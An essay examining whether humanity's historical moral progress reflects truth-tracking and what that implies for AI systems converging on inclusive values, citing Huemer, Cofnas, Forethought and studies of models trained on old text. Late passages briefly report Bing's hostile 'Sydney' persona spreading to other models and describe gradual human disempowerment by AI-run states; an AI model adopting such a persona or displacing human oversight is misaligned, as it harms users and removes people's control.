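More results are coming. The University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* dates the survey's eighth wave to 2024–2026, and the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* reports that interviews for its new round began in December 2025. If Asia and Africa are following the West with a delay, the gaps on divorce and homosexuality should start to close in this wave or the next few. Anyone who expects this can write down now how much they think the gaps will narrow, and by when.

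## Deciding which causes explain the trend that remains

Suppose some real change remains after all these corrections, and people in many countries have come to reject slavery, torture and the exclusion of women from politics. Huemer thinks this happened because people gradually recognised moral truths. His critics think ordinary causes, such as self-interest or rising incomes, would have produced much the same history whether or not moral truths exist.

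### Huemer's argument from coincidence

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer grants that each change has a local explanation. Lincoln freed most American slaves to help win the Civil War, because emancipation raised Union morale and encouraged slaves to escape from the South. But slavery also ended in countries that had no such war. Industry may have made slavery unprofitable everywhere, but that would not explain why women got the vote or why torture and conquest lost their appeal. Each separate explanation adds a coincidence. If Huemer's nine issues had each been equally likely to move in either direction, independently of the others, the chance of all nine moving in the liberal direction would have been 1 in 512. The shared direction still needs a cause even though the issues influenced one another and so amount to far fewer than nine independent cases.

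Huemer doubts that the cause is biological, because no gene for racism died out when America's segregation laws ended in the 1960s. He adds that evolution and culture would lead us to expect loyalty to one's own group and harsh punishment of unfaithful wives. Liberal values go against both, which suggests to him that people are overcoming a bias.

Huemer's own explanation relies on reformers, the few people in any society whose moral views are ahead of their neighbours', usually only slightly. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but would not extend it to atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's version, the next generation could extend it further. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they are more rational than their opponents and more likely to be writers, professors or leaders. On this account, the injustice of slavery made abolition predictable without physically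 causing anything, because people tend to discover injustices and then abolish them.

The claim about influential people is the weakest part. Huemer's examples of past illiberalism include Aristotle on slavery, and Nietzsche, Henry Adams and Zola on war. Some of these writers are among the most influential ever.

How strongly the trend supports moral truth depends on which alternatives one considers. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent credence that moral beliefs track moral truth, and thinks the trend would then be 80 per cent probable. If the only alternative is a string of coincidences, with a 1 per cent chance of producing the trend, their credence should rise to

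$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.01} \approx 0.95$$

Now suppose they split the other 80 per cent equally between coincidence and some natural cause that affects all the issues and had a 60 per cent chance of producing the trend. Their credence in moral truth then rises only to 40 per cent, while their credence in the natural cause rises to 59 per cent. The likelihood ratio of moral truth to the natural cause is just 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3. These figures are invented, but they show why Huemer's critics need only one believable natural cause and don't have to defend coincidence.

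### Self-interest and empathy

Cofnas offers two explanations. The first is that most people dislike being bullied, robbed or killed, so majorities tend to demand protection whenever they have enough power to get it. One group's success then encourages others. In 1780 Bett, an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, heard the state's new constitution read aloud, including its statement that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Olympe de Gouges answered the French Declaration of the Rights of Man with a declaration of the rights of woman, though the revolutionaries executed her and Frenchwomen did not get the vote until 1944. Cofnas asks why, if the American colonists had recognised a moral truth about equality, they applied it only to themselves.

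His second cause is empathy. As life becomes safer, people grow more sensitive to the violence that remains. European crowds once watched criminals burn. Governments later hanged them in public, then in private, and in many countries eventually stopped executing anyone. Abolitionists appealed to this sensitivity when they handed out drawings of the conditions on slave ships.

Some of Huemer's evidence may be explained without any change in values. The American murder rate fell by about half after the 1990s, but few people would attribute this to Americans disapproving of murder more strongly. A Yanomamö warrior from the Amazon told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but could not trust their enemies to stop. If a government began punishing raiders, such people could have the peace they already wanted.

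Cofnas calls these causes non-truth-tracking because we can explain the resulting beliefs without assuming that they are true. On the usual account, empathy evolved because our ancestors passed on more of their genes by helping relatives and those who might return the favour. Some realists reply that empathy is how people perceive that suffering matters, and that evolution also produced eyesight, which is reliable. But seeing a cliff helped our ancestors survive, whereas it is much harder to say how perceiving a moral truth would have helped them, apart from any benefits of cooperation.

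Self-interest explains why slaves wanted freedom but not why British petitioners who gained nothing from abolition supported it, so Cofnas also appeals to empathy. Together, the two motives can explain almost any outcome, because he can attribute a concession to empathy and a refusal to self-interest. He also makes a claim that evidence could more easily refute, that liberal concern has spread much further within societies than between them. The American government spends less than 1 per cent of its budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey 57 per cent of likely voters thought it spent too much on aid. These figures fit his theory, but Huemer can attribute them to a bias that people haven't yet overcome.

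Cofnas argues that if both moral realists and their opponents should expect convergence, convergence alone supports neither side. He does not claim to have disproved realism.

### Arvan's reply

In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (2021), Marcus Arvan accepts Cofnas's argument against realists like Huemer, who hold that moral facts do not depend on what anyone wants. But Arvan thinks Cofnas's history supports another kind of realism, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes and holds that moral facts are facts about how people can best achieve their own ends. On this view, people who pursue their interests intelligently are tracking moral truth.

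Philosophers in this tradition disagree about how self-interest leads to liberal values. David Gauthier argues that markets leave people with problems such as pollution and concentrated power, which they can solve only by agreeing on terms that everyone could accept. Arvan starts from how little anyone knows about their own future, and argues that a prudent person avoids lying, stealing and killing because these acts routinely bring disaster on those who commit them. Peter Vanderschraaf uses models in which people learn from repeated bargaining and tend to settle near equal shares. Arvan points out that each theory implies something about how societies become liberal, so historical evidence could support one over another.

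The usual objection is that this is prudence rather than morality. Arvan replies that philosophers disagree about whether morality must be independent of people's wants, and that many ordinary people don't assume that it must be.

A harder problem is whose interest counts. Arvan concedes that kings, tyrants and slaveholders may profit from oppression for their whole lives. Slavery may have been against the long-term interests of a Southern planter's class or his grandchildren, but that gave a planter who died rich in 1850, before the Civil War, no selfish reason to free anyone. Arvan says such cases raise the question of whether moral rules apply to everybody in all circumstances. Readers who are sure that the planter acted wrongly have a good reason to doubt that morality reduces to self-interest, even if self-interest explains much of the history.

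### Mutual influence and shared problems

Hopster's point that issues and countries influenced one another makes the coincidence Huemer describes less striking. Hopster also tries to explain why the common direction was liberal. Societies became richer, healthier and better informed over the same period, and those that face similar problems often find similar solutions. Wage labour gave employers an alternative to slavery, which made abolition easier to imagine. Trade and migration brought together strangers who needed rules they could all accept. After 1945, many governments drew the same lessons from Nazi rule.

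Hopster thinks reasoning also plays a part in this, because people dislike being caught in an inconsistency. Someone who condemns dog fighting may struggle to say why factory farming is different. But they can become consistent either by giving up meat or by deciding that dog fighting is fine, so the pressure to be consistent doesn't determine which way they change. Hopster thinks the direction depends on experience and on who takes part in the argument. When women or former slaves join a debate they had been absent from, its conclusions tend to change.

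This explains the timing better than moral truth does. If slavery is wrong in Huemer's sense, it was just as wrong in the year 1000, when people had already heard arguments against it. Huemer can answer that small steps take centuries to add up, but he then has to explain why so many came within two hundred years.

Hopster's explanation is easier to fit to the past than to use for prediction. It also gives luck a larger role than Cofnas likes. If Germany had won the Second World War, governments would have had a different shared experience and might have drawn illiberal lessons from it.

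### Wealth and security

Robin Hanson thinks wealth explains the pattern far better than moral learning does (*Testing Moral Progress*, Overcoming Bias). One of the two main ways national values differ is closely linked to average income. According to Hanson, richer countries have more of the values linked to income, countries acquire them as they grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in these values. Within a country, though, the rich hold them no more than the poor do.

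The last point answers one of Huemer's objections, that wealth can't make people liberal because the aristocrats of the past were wealthy and oppressed everyone else. If Hanson is right, liberalism depends on whether the whole society is rich. Other habits also vary differently with personal and national wealth. Rich people, for example, save more than their poorer neighbours, but rich countries do not save more than poor ones.

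Hanson gives no figures in the post, and his case that wealth causes the values relies partly on an analogy. Rich countries have more televisions, but televisions did not make them rich. Values, unlike televisions, could make a country richer, since letting women work and strangers trade may increase its wealth.

He also argues against Huemer that a rational person can't expect their opinion to keep moving in a known direction. Anyone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will turn them further against slavery should turn further against it today. Rational learning should therefore look like a random walk, whereas Huemer describes a steady trend. This objection works against a theory of ideal learners, but Huemer's theory is about biased people who slowly become less biased, and that process could be steady.

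Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell, whose theory Cofnas summarises, think inclusiveness depends mainly on security from threat. For our ancestors, strangers could bring disease, violence and competition for food, or they could bring trade and mates. Buchanan and Powell suggest that people evolved to respond to either situation, becoming exclusive when outsiders seem dangerous and more inclusive when conditions are safe. In their theory, prosperity encourages inclusiveness by making life less harsh.

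Cofnas objects that men oppressed women because women had less power, not because men thought women carried disease or were about to attack. If he is right, the theory could still explain the better treatment of foreigners and minorities, but it can hardly explain the better treatment of women, the largest gain on Huemer's list.

### Whether moral truth or moral reasoning adds anything

In *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, Leffler (2024) uses this variety of causes to argue against Huemer. People pick up moral beliefs from teachers, friends and fashion, and reason from whatever values they already hold. These influences can spread false beliefs as easily as true ones. If they have no connection with the moral facts that Huemer believes in, our beliefs match those facts only by luck. If they do have one, Huemer has to explain it, and all he can offer is facts that cause nothing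 and an intuition that somehow detects them. His theory gives us no way to tell whether a reformer has seen a truth or made a mistake.

Leffler contrasts this with the theory that trade makes countries think better of one another and so makes them more peaceful. That theory makes a testable prediction, though it has trouble explaining why Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite trading heavily. Huemer replies to the worry that moral facts cause nothing by noting that mathematical facts cause nothing either, yet people know some mathematics. But mathematicians can check one another's proofs, and he needs a comparable way to check moral intuitions.

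Leffler's argument assumes that moral progress has occurred, and it still allows for moral knowledge if moral facts are ordinary natural facts or depend on human attitudes. Sauer rejects even the convergence that Huemer wants to explain, because he thinks cultures agreed about much of morality from the start.

Many people who reject Huemer's intuitions still credit moral argument with changing history, as Singer does with his escalator. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examine the claim that large numbers of people reasoned their way to better beliefs, and conclude that nobody knows whether they did. Their main example is a theory by Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, in which people learn new facts, notice that they have been treating similar cases differently, and change their minds.

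The laboratory evidence for this theory comes from studies of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five lives at the cost of one. In one study, changing the order in which people read two versions of the problem moved their answers by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Giving up a belief in slavery is a much larger change. Small shifts might add up if people reasoned often and the shifts lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has measured either. They also cite a review in which most experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection had no significant effect on moral judgments.

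It is no easier to show from historical cases that new knowledge changed people's morals. A historian needs to know that the same people gained the knowledge and changed their views, that the knowledge came first, and that nothing else caused both. For example, people who make friends with members of a minority may become more tolerant, or tolerant people may be more willing to make such friends. Psychologists who study contact between groups find that it increases tolerance mainly by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by adding knowledge, which is closer to Cofnas's account than to Kumar and Campbell's.

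Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Huemer, because his account requires only a few people to reason well. Their views could then spread through prestige, law or conformity. Rehren and Blunden call this spread an indirect effect of reasoning and set it aside. But Huemer also says reformers win partly by arguing better than their opponents, which would help them only if their audiences respond to good arguments.

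### Williams's test

Knowing what caused a change does not settle whether the new view deserved to win. In a lecture published in 2000, Bernard Williams proposed that a history vindicates the winning view if people who held the old one had reason, by their own standards, to see the change as an improvement, even if they were too stubborn to admit it.

Plate tectonics passes this test. In the 1950s most American geologists believed that the continents had never moved. In 1966 researchers at the Lamont observatory, a centre of opposition to continental drift, analysed magnetic stripes in the floor of the Pacific. The stripes on either side of an underwater ridge were mirror images, as they would be if new sea floor formed at the ridge and spread both ways. Opponents of drift already trusted such measurements, so they had reason to change their minds, and most soon did.

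Williams thought that liberalism as a whole did not win by giving its opponents reasons they could accept. Defenders of Europe's old order believed that God had given kings their authority and other people their stations in life. Liberals answered with arguments about consent and individual freedom, but these gave people who cared little about those ideas no reason to change their minds. By the time most people did care about them, liberalism had largely won.

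The result is more mixed if we take the changes one at a time. Judges who used torture wanted to find out who was guilty, so they had reason to accept their critics' point that an innocent person in enough pain will confess. Massachusetts slaveholders who had endorsed a constitution declaring everyone free and equal were in a similar position when Bett sued. Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people cannot deliberate for themselves, and he was wrong about the people his society enslaved, so even he might have lost the argument by his own standards. But a persecutor who thought heretics were leading their neighbours to hell had much less reason to accept religious freedom, and an Assyrian king already knew how much his victims suffered, since he boasted of it.

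Huemer could say that some people's standards are so distorted that they have no reason to accept even a moral truth. That may be true, but the winners of any dispute can say it about the losers, so it is no evidence that the winners were right. Passing the test doesn't prove the winners right either, because both sides may share a false assumption. Still, a change that passes the test is better evidence of learning than one in which the losers merely gave in or died out.

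### What each cause predicts

Each of these causes could have produced the trend so far, so the useful evidence comes from situations in which they would have different effects. Some of the predictions below go beyond the original sources.

| Cause | If incomes fall | If a group cannot press its claims | If an illiberal state becomes dominant | How values change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral truth | Most gains last | Concern still grows, perhaps slowly | Most gains last | Conversion, led by reformers |
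| Self-interest | Gains last where majorities keep power | Little concern | Gains last where majorities can defend them | Conversion through bargaining and protest |
| Empathy | Gains last unless violence rises | Concern grows if people see the suffering | Gains last unless violence rises | Conversion through contact and safety |
| Mutual influence and shared problems | Depends on the lessons people draw | Depends on who joins the debate | Values shift toward the new leader's | Conversion, spreading between countries |
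| Wealth | Gains shrink | Concern grows with national income | Gains last if incomes hold | Conversion or replacement of generations |
| Security | Gains shrink if outsiders seem threatening | Concern grows if the group seems harmless | Gains shrink if people feel threatened | Conversion as threats pass |

Selection among societies would instead bring change by replacement, without requiring anyone to change their mind. (The causes also differ in whether they could act on anything other than human beings.)

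*Falling incomes.* Economies across the former Soviet Union collapsed in the 1990s. In Inglehart's surveys, people in several of these countries became more concerned with survival and less with self-expression, as the wealth theory predicts. But public order and the dominant state had also collapsed, so security and influence could explain the shift equally well. Greece is a better test because it lost about a quarter of its output after 2008 without a war or a change of alliances. A neo-Nazi party won 7 per cent of the vote in 2012, but Greece extended civil partnerships to same-sex couples in 2015 and marriage in 2024. Hanson could reply that Greece was still rich by historical standards, but the case at least shows that a severe fall in income need not reverse liberal change.

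Wartime evidence partly supports Buchanan and Powell's threat-based explanation. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the American government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens. But Britain gave most women over 30 the vote in February 1918, while it was still fighting Germany. That fits Cofnas's complaint that the treatment of women had little to do with fear.

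Children cannot vote or go on strike to demand better treatment, yet Sweden banned parents from hitting them in 1979, and dozens of countries have followed. These bans are evidence against self-interest as the only cause, but empathy and moral truth explain them equally well. The evidence on animals is mixed. Cofnas reports growing concern for their welfare throughout the world, but the number in factory farms has also grown. Self-interest seems to be a better predictor of how people treat the powerless than of what they say about them.

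*A new dominant state.* When the United States overtook Britain, one liberal power replaced another, so the change was a weak test of whether values follow power. Eastern Europe is a better test. Its governments adopted Soviet institutions under Soviet control, and after 1989 several of them quickly adopted Western ones, partly to join the European Union. Laws evidently change with the dominant power, but beliefs can change more slowly. Eastern Germans are still much less religious than western Germans, decades after the fall of a government that discouraged religion. Since values can outlast the state that promoted them even if they aren't true, lasting gains are weaker evidence for Huemer than the table might suggest.

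*Conversion or replacement.* Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2023, according to Gallup. About 46 per cent of American adults in 2023 had been too young to count as adults in 1996. Suppose that all these newcomers supported it and that nobody else changed their mind. Support would then have reached only

$$0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.27 \approx 0.61$$

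The older people who died in between were less supportive than average, so the true limit is a few points higher, but it is still below 71 per cent. Millions of people must therefore have changed their minds, and replacement can't be the whole explanation. But every cause in the table allows for conversion, so this does little to help us choose between them.

None of these cases is a proper test, because anyone can pick examples after the event. A better test would be to take every country whose income fell sharply between two rounds of the World Values Survey, write down what each theory predicts, and only then look at the survey answers. The empathy and moral truth theories would still be the hardest to tell apart, because they make nearly the same predictions throughout the table.

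A cause that does not track truth can still do much good. If better policing prevents a murder, the person it saves benefits just as much even if the would-be murderer's values stayed the same. Sauer bases his optimism on processes of this kind. But such a cause has no particular tendency to stop where it begins to do harm. Rising incomes may have made people gentler with one another, but they also paid for factory farms.

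## How far to discount conclusions about AI

The cause of the trend matters most to people who want to extend it to AI. They argue that humanity became more inclusive as it became more knowledgeable and cooperative, so AI systems that know more and cooperate better than we do should be even more inclusive.

The best case for this conclusion draws on Singer and Huemer, although neither was writing about AI. Singer expected rational, social beings in a remote galaxy to tend toward impartiality, and Huemer credits reformers who reasoned better than their neighbours with the historical trend. An advanced AI system might reason better than any reformer, and it would have no slaves to lose or tribe to favour. It might reach in a week moral conclusions that took people centuries. Its makers would not need to choose its values perfectly, since it would correct their mistakes.

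Some people trust reflection a great deal. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that, in the right conditions, even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and achieving most of that value.

### Why past progress is weak evidence for convergence

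Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less hopeful, partly because their standard is demanding. Most people with power would have to reach the same moral view, the view would have to be correct, and they would have to want to act on it. Someone who likes helping the poor, and would keep doing so even after learning that something else did more good, does not meet the last condition.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that prevailing views on slavery, women and democracy have improved over the past few centuries, but they suggest several explanations under which the improvement would not continue. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave, and different values could easily have spread instead. If China had had the industrial revolution, modern values might be less individualistic, and if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian. Or liberal values may suit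 industrial and post-industrial economies, which gives little reason to expect them to suit an economy where human labour is worthless. Or globalisation may have rewarded countries for conforming, since conformity makes trade easier and war less likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't show that any of these explanations is right, but the inference from past progress to AI holds only if all of them are mostly wrong.

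Even a cause that reliably produced moral progress in the past may be unable to produce the progress that remains. Much of the past progress came when mistreated groups argued, protested and went on strike, which chickens can't do. People may soon be able to design digital minds that never complain and sincerely enjoy their servitude, even though it might still be wrong. People who will never exist can't complain either, though on some views their nonexistence is a loss.

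Today's moral agreement may also be shallower than it looks. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth, largely because these help with almost any other aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a new hospital. But if they had the technology to redesign lives completely, the first might create a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which would appal the second. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to people walking from one spot in different directions, who are still close together after 10 metres but not after 100 miles. If they are right, more knowledge and power could make people's values diverge, the opposite of what we would expect from the inference.

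They don't expect philosophy to make people's moral views converge. If there are objective moral truths, the correct view may seem so alien that people who learn it are not moved by it, or that people avoid learning it. If there are none, people who start with different values have no shared view to converge on. Two utilitarians could agree on everything except which experiences are best, and still have very different ideas of a perfect future.

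This last argument depends on how much agreement is needed. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the possible value, so even small disagreements could lose much of it. A reader who only hopes that AI systems won't torture or enslave anyone needs far less agreement. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best, for example, would presumably both oppose torture.

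### How much selection takes away

The size of the discount depends on how probable the apparent trend would be without any truth-tracking cause. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that, before looking at history, someone sees a 25 per cent chance that a truth-tracking cause has shaped human values. They think that the trend would be 80 per cent probable with such a cause and 10 per cent probable without one. After looking at history, their credence should be

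$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.8}{0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.1} \approx 0.73$$

The 10 per cent is too low if selection can produce the same appearance. A random walk looks like progress to the people at the end of it, historians forget what left the moral circle, and one vote in the British Parliament can appear on a chart as several abolitions. If these effects raise the 10 per cent to 60 per cent, the credence falls to

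$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.8}{0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.6} \approx 0.31$$

The likelihood ratio has dropped from 8 to about 1.3, so the historical evidence raises this person's confidence only from 25 to 31 per cent. The table shows how the result changes when the 80 per cent stays fixed and the other inputs vary.

| Credence before looking at history | Trend 10% probable without the cause | 30% | 60% | 80% |
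|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| 25% | 73% | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| 50% | 89% | 73% | 57% | 50% |

People who start far apart remain so if they accept a heavy discount. In the 60 per cent column, someone who began at 10 per cent ends at 13, and someone who began at 50 ends at 57, so their dispute about AI would have little to do with history.

Selection should also raise the 80 per cent a little, because it can create the appearance of a trend whether or not a truth-tracking cause exists. Suppose it does so five times in nine. The 10 per cent then rises to 60 per cent and the 80 per cent to 91, and the final credence is 34 per cent instead of 31.

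A more serious mistake is to count overlapping biases twice. Suppose an investigator finds five selection effects and halves the likelihood ratio for each. The ratio falls from 8 to 0.25, and the credence falls to about 8 per cent, well below the 25 per cent it started from. The trend would then count as evidence against a truth-tracking cause. Selection can make the trend worthless as evidence, but lowering the credence below its starting point requires a further argument.

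The discounts went wrong because the biases overlap. A historian who chooses moral issues by present standards will leave out neglected graves and sacred animals, so judging by present standards and forgetting the excluded issues are largely one bias. It is safer to make a single estimate of how probable the whole record would be without a truth-tracking cause. That estimate should also allow for natural causes such as rising incomes, and for corrections that favour Huemer, such as the correction for gentle societies that conquest removed.

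### Which causes would act on AI

A truth-tracking cause that shaped human history might not affect AI. Some of the other causes might, and each needs asking about separately.

Reasoned insight is the most likely to carry over, since the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on who is considering it. But Singer's account begins with beings who live in groups and have to justify themselves to others. A system that could get what it wanted without anyone's agreement would have less use for justifications. An AI system might also understand morality without caring about it. Philosophers disagree about whether believing something is wrong necessarily gives one some motive to avoid it. If it doesn't, a system could argue well against cruelty without being any less cruel.

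In Inglehart's theory and in Buchanan and Powell's, wealth and security work through human feelings. Machines did not grow up hungry or descend from ancestors who caught diseases from strangers. Wealth could still affect the people who own the machines. Forethought considers the argument that once people have satisfied their selfish wants, they will spend most of any further wealth on others. Billionaires are a discouraging precedent, because they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would yield at a 5 per cent real return. Some selfish wants also have no obvious limit, such as the desire to own more galaxies than a rival.

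Groups that won better treatment by pressing their claims usually had something the other side needed, such as their labour. People could press claims against AI systems or their owners as long as they had similar leverage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments became responsive to citizens largely because they relied on them for labour, taxes and military service. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. They argue that investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations of autocratic rule.

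If dependence is what widened the moral circle, AI would not inherit that cause and would also remove it from human societies. Labour has earned about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits instead would have little incentive to let its citizens vote, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technical progress, and a long stall would certainly delay them. Dependence also can't be the only cause, since Sweden did not need children's taxes when it banned parents from hitting them.

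Competition among groups limited how harmful a culture could become. According to Kulveit and colleagues, customs that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when it lost out to others. This worked, though imperfectly, because communities needed their members to be fed and willing to take part. A company or state that ran mainly on AI could beat its rivals even while the people in it did badly, and one that required people to oversee every decision might lose to one that did not.

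Machines can also spread a culture of their own. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that even models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, adopted the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models reproduced it easily, regardless of whether it was good for people.

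Competition might favour kinder values in the long run. Forethought points out that people who care about future generations tend to save more, so their share of the world's wealth could grow even if they persuade no one. However, selfish people who save as much would see their share grow just as fast, and people may make the important decisions about AI long before compound interest makes much difference.

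### Why a language model's liberal answers are not an independent case

Today's chatbots give liberal answers when asked whether slavery was wrong or whether women should vote. But a chatbot's agreement is no more an independent case than that of a country that copied its constitution. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote. Most of that text is recent, and nearly all of it comes from societies that prevailed or whose writings the winners kept. Developers then train the model further to give the kinds of answers they want.

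Researchers have found traces of particular societies' values in models' answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of five of OpenAI's GPT models with national surveys. The values of all five resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever cultural setting the prompt specified. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) says that GPT-3, a much older model, had an "American Accent" in its values, and attributes this to training data that was mostly in English and from the United States.

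Language doesn't always influence models along national lines. *Clash of Languages* (2026) finds that the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. No language leans the same way on every topic, because the gap between two languages can narrow or reverse when the topic changes. Political neutrality is not quite the same as moral belief, but a position that a model reached by reasoning should not change when the user switches to Chinese.

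Agreement among many models adds little evidence. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) observe in *Introducing talkie* that modern models are closely related because they all learned from the web, directly or through the output of other models that did. If the answers of 20 models had a correlation of 0.9 (an invented figure), the formula for the effective number of cases would give 20 ÷ 18.1, or about 1.1 independent cases.

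Levine and colleagues built a model, talkie, that shows how much a model's moral answers depend on its training text. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1931. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared talkie's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 12 moral questions, including contraception, spanking and whether a married woman should take a job her family doesn't need. The two models gave opposite answers to ten. On marriage between people of different races, talkie's answer was that it would fail because racial differences were hostile to harmony.

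The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The researchers chose contested questions, some of them because opinion had moved so far. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in nearly a third of the initial trials, so the researchers made it choose. GPT-5.5 is also much more capable, and a defender of convergence could attribute the difference to its ability. Levine and colleagues have built a "modern twin" of talkie that allows a fairer comparison. It has the same design and used the same amount of computing, but was trained on the web. If the twin gives liberal answers to the same 12 questions, greater ability can't be the reason.

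Other models trained on old text have picked up its prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on writing from before 1918. When the researchers prompted one with a period phrase about "the Jewish question", it produced the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This was a single sample, and the prompt invited it. Nobody would take it as evidence that intelligent minds converge on antisemitism, so the liberal answers of a model trained on modern text shouldn't count as evidence that they converge on liberal values.

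Old models can also change how people see the past. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people in Britain and the United States talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral views. Before the conversations, both groups thought on average that people a century ago had cared more about being kind, honest, nice and good than people do now. Those who talked to talkie then lowered their rating of the past from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while the other group's rating barely changed. The researchers see this as correcting the illusion of moral decline. But the exercise was mostly about questions like contraception and women's work, so some participants may have lowered their rating of people in the past just for disagreeing with them.

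### Teaching a model the direction of history

Researchers could try to teach AI systems the trend instead of waiting for them to continue it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* to do this. They worry that systems trained on today's preferences will entrench today's moral mistakes, and they want systems that can anticipate how values will change.

The researchers took Meta's Llama 3 model in two sizes and trained it further on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The resulting 18 models stood in for people of the past. The researchers used a long moral questionnaire to summarize each model's values as 19 numbers. They then trained another model on the stand-ins' preferences, century by century, and scored how close it came to the values of the century it had reached or of later ones.

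The simplest method copies the preferences of the current century. Other methods extrapolate. Suppose that the eighteenth-century model prefers answer B to some question, which scores −1, and the nineteenth-century model prefers answer A, which scores +1. Continuing the line to the twentieth century gives

$$2 \times 1 - (-1) = 3$$

so the algorithm includes the preference for A three times in the training data. A more elaborate method fits a curve through three centuries and looks two centuries ahead.

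On the test of predicting later values, copying the current century scored best, with 31.7 out of 45, followed by the straight line with 31.3 and the curve with 30.1. Copying the present is also the best forecast of a random walk. On a test in which human and AI values influenced each other, the curve scored slightly higher than copying, 39.0 to 38.6. These results deserve little weight, though, because Qiu and colleagues call them exploratory and say that their stand-ins reflect historical values only weakly.

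The scoring has a problem that better models would not fix. It measures progress by closeness to the values of later centuries, and gives the most distant centuries extra weight. Qiu and colleagues therefore assume that later values are better, which is the assumption Yudkowsky mocked with his imaginary chart. They say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, and they don't favour liberty over piety. But if European values had drifted toward slavery, a system that anticipated the drift would have earned a high score.

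The stand-ins are also less historical than they look. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before it was trained on medieval text, and another modern model had cleaned up the old texts and put them into modern English. The stand-ins' answers to basic moral questions hardly differed from century to century. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been stable, but the answers may partly reflect Llama's modern training. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns of this danger. In its experiments, modern models trained further on old writing produced imitations that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from authentic texts.

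Later projects have avoided the problem by training only on old text, as talkie's makers did. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model about half talkie's size, trained on 54 billion tokens of text up to that year. Some modern influence can still get in. Talkie's output reflects knowledge of the United Nations, and Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to grade its answers while they taught it to hold a conversation. After this training, a smaller version wrote in bullet-pointed lists. Even a perfect model of old writing would not be a model of past people, because the written record is a biased sample of how they behaved (*Chronologic*, 2026).

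All these models are limited by the fact that real history supplies "only one single trajectory", as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge of their own data. Their texts are almost entirely in English, so the trajectory is mostly that of one lineage. A better test of convergence would train separate models on the writings of societies that had little contact, give all of them the same new facts and arguments, and see whether their moral views moved closer together. Researchers have begun to build models that could be used in such a test. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), for example, presents a classical Chinese model whose knowledge of later times is deliberately limited.

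### What the discount leaves in place

The discount weakens one argument for convergence but doesn't affect the other arguments for or against it. It is not evidence that AI systems will be cruel or indifferent.

The earlier example can be extended to AI. Suppose that advanced AI has a 50 per cent chance of turning out inclusive if a truth-tracking cause exists, and a 20 per cent chance if none does, perhaps because its developers trained it well. Someone who knew no history and put the chance of such a cause at 25 per cent would expect inclusive AI with a probability of

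$$0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.275$$

Taking the historical trend at face value raises this from 27.5 to 41.8 per cent. Discounting the trend lowers it to 29.2 per cent. Only a separate argument, such as the one about states that no longer need their citizens, could take it below 27.5 per cent.

Forethought also gives a practical reason to take broad convergence seriously. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish three possibilities: almost no beings with different preferences converge, even in good conditions; humans converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems; or a fair share of humans, aliens and AI systems all converge. Many people believe that only humans would converge, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find this less plausible than they used to, because the preferences humans share are too vague to lead everyone to the same precise view. Something else would have to make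 people converge, such as better arguments for the correct view or something in the nature of good experiences, and it might well make other minds converge too.

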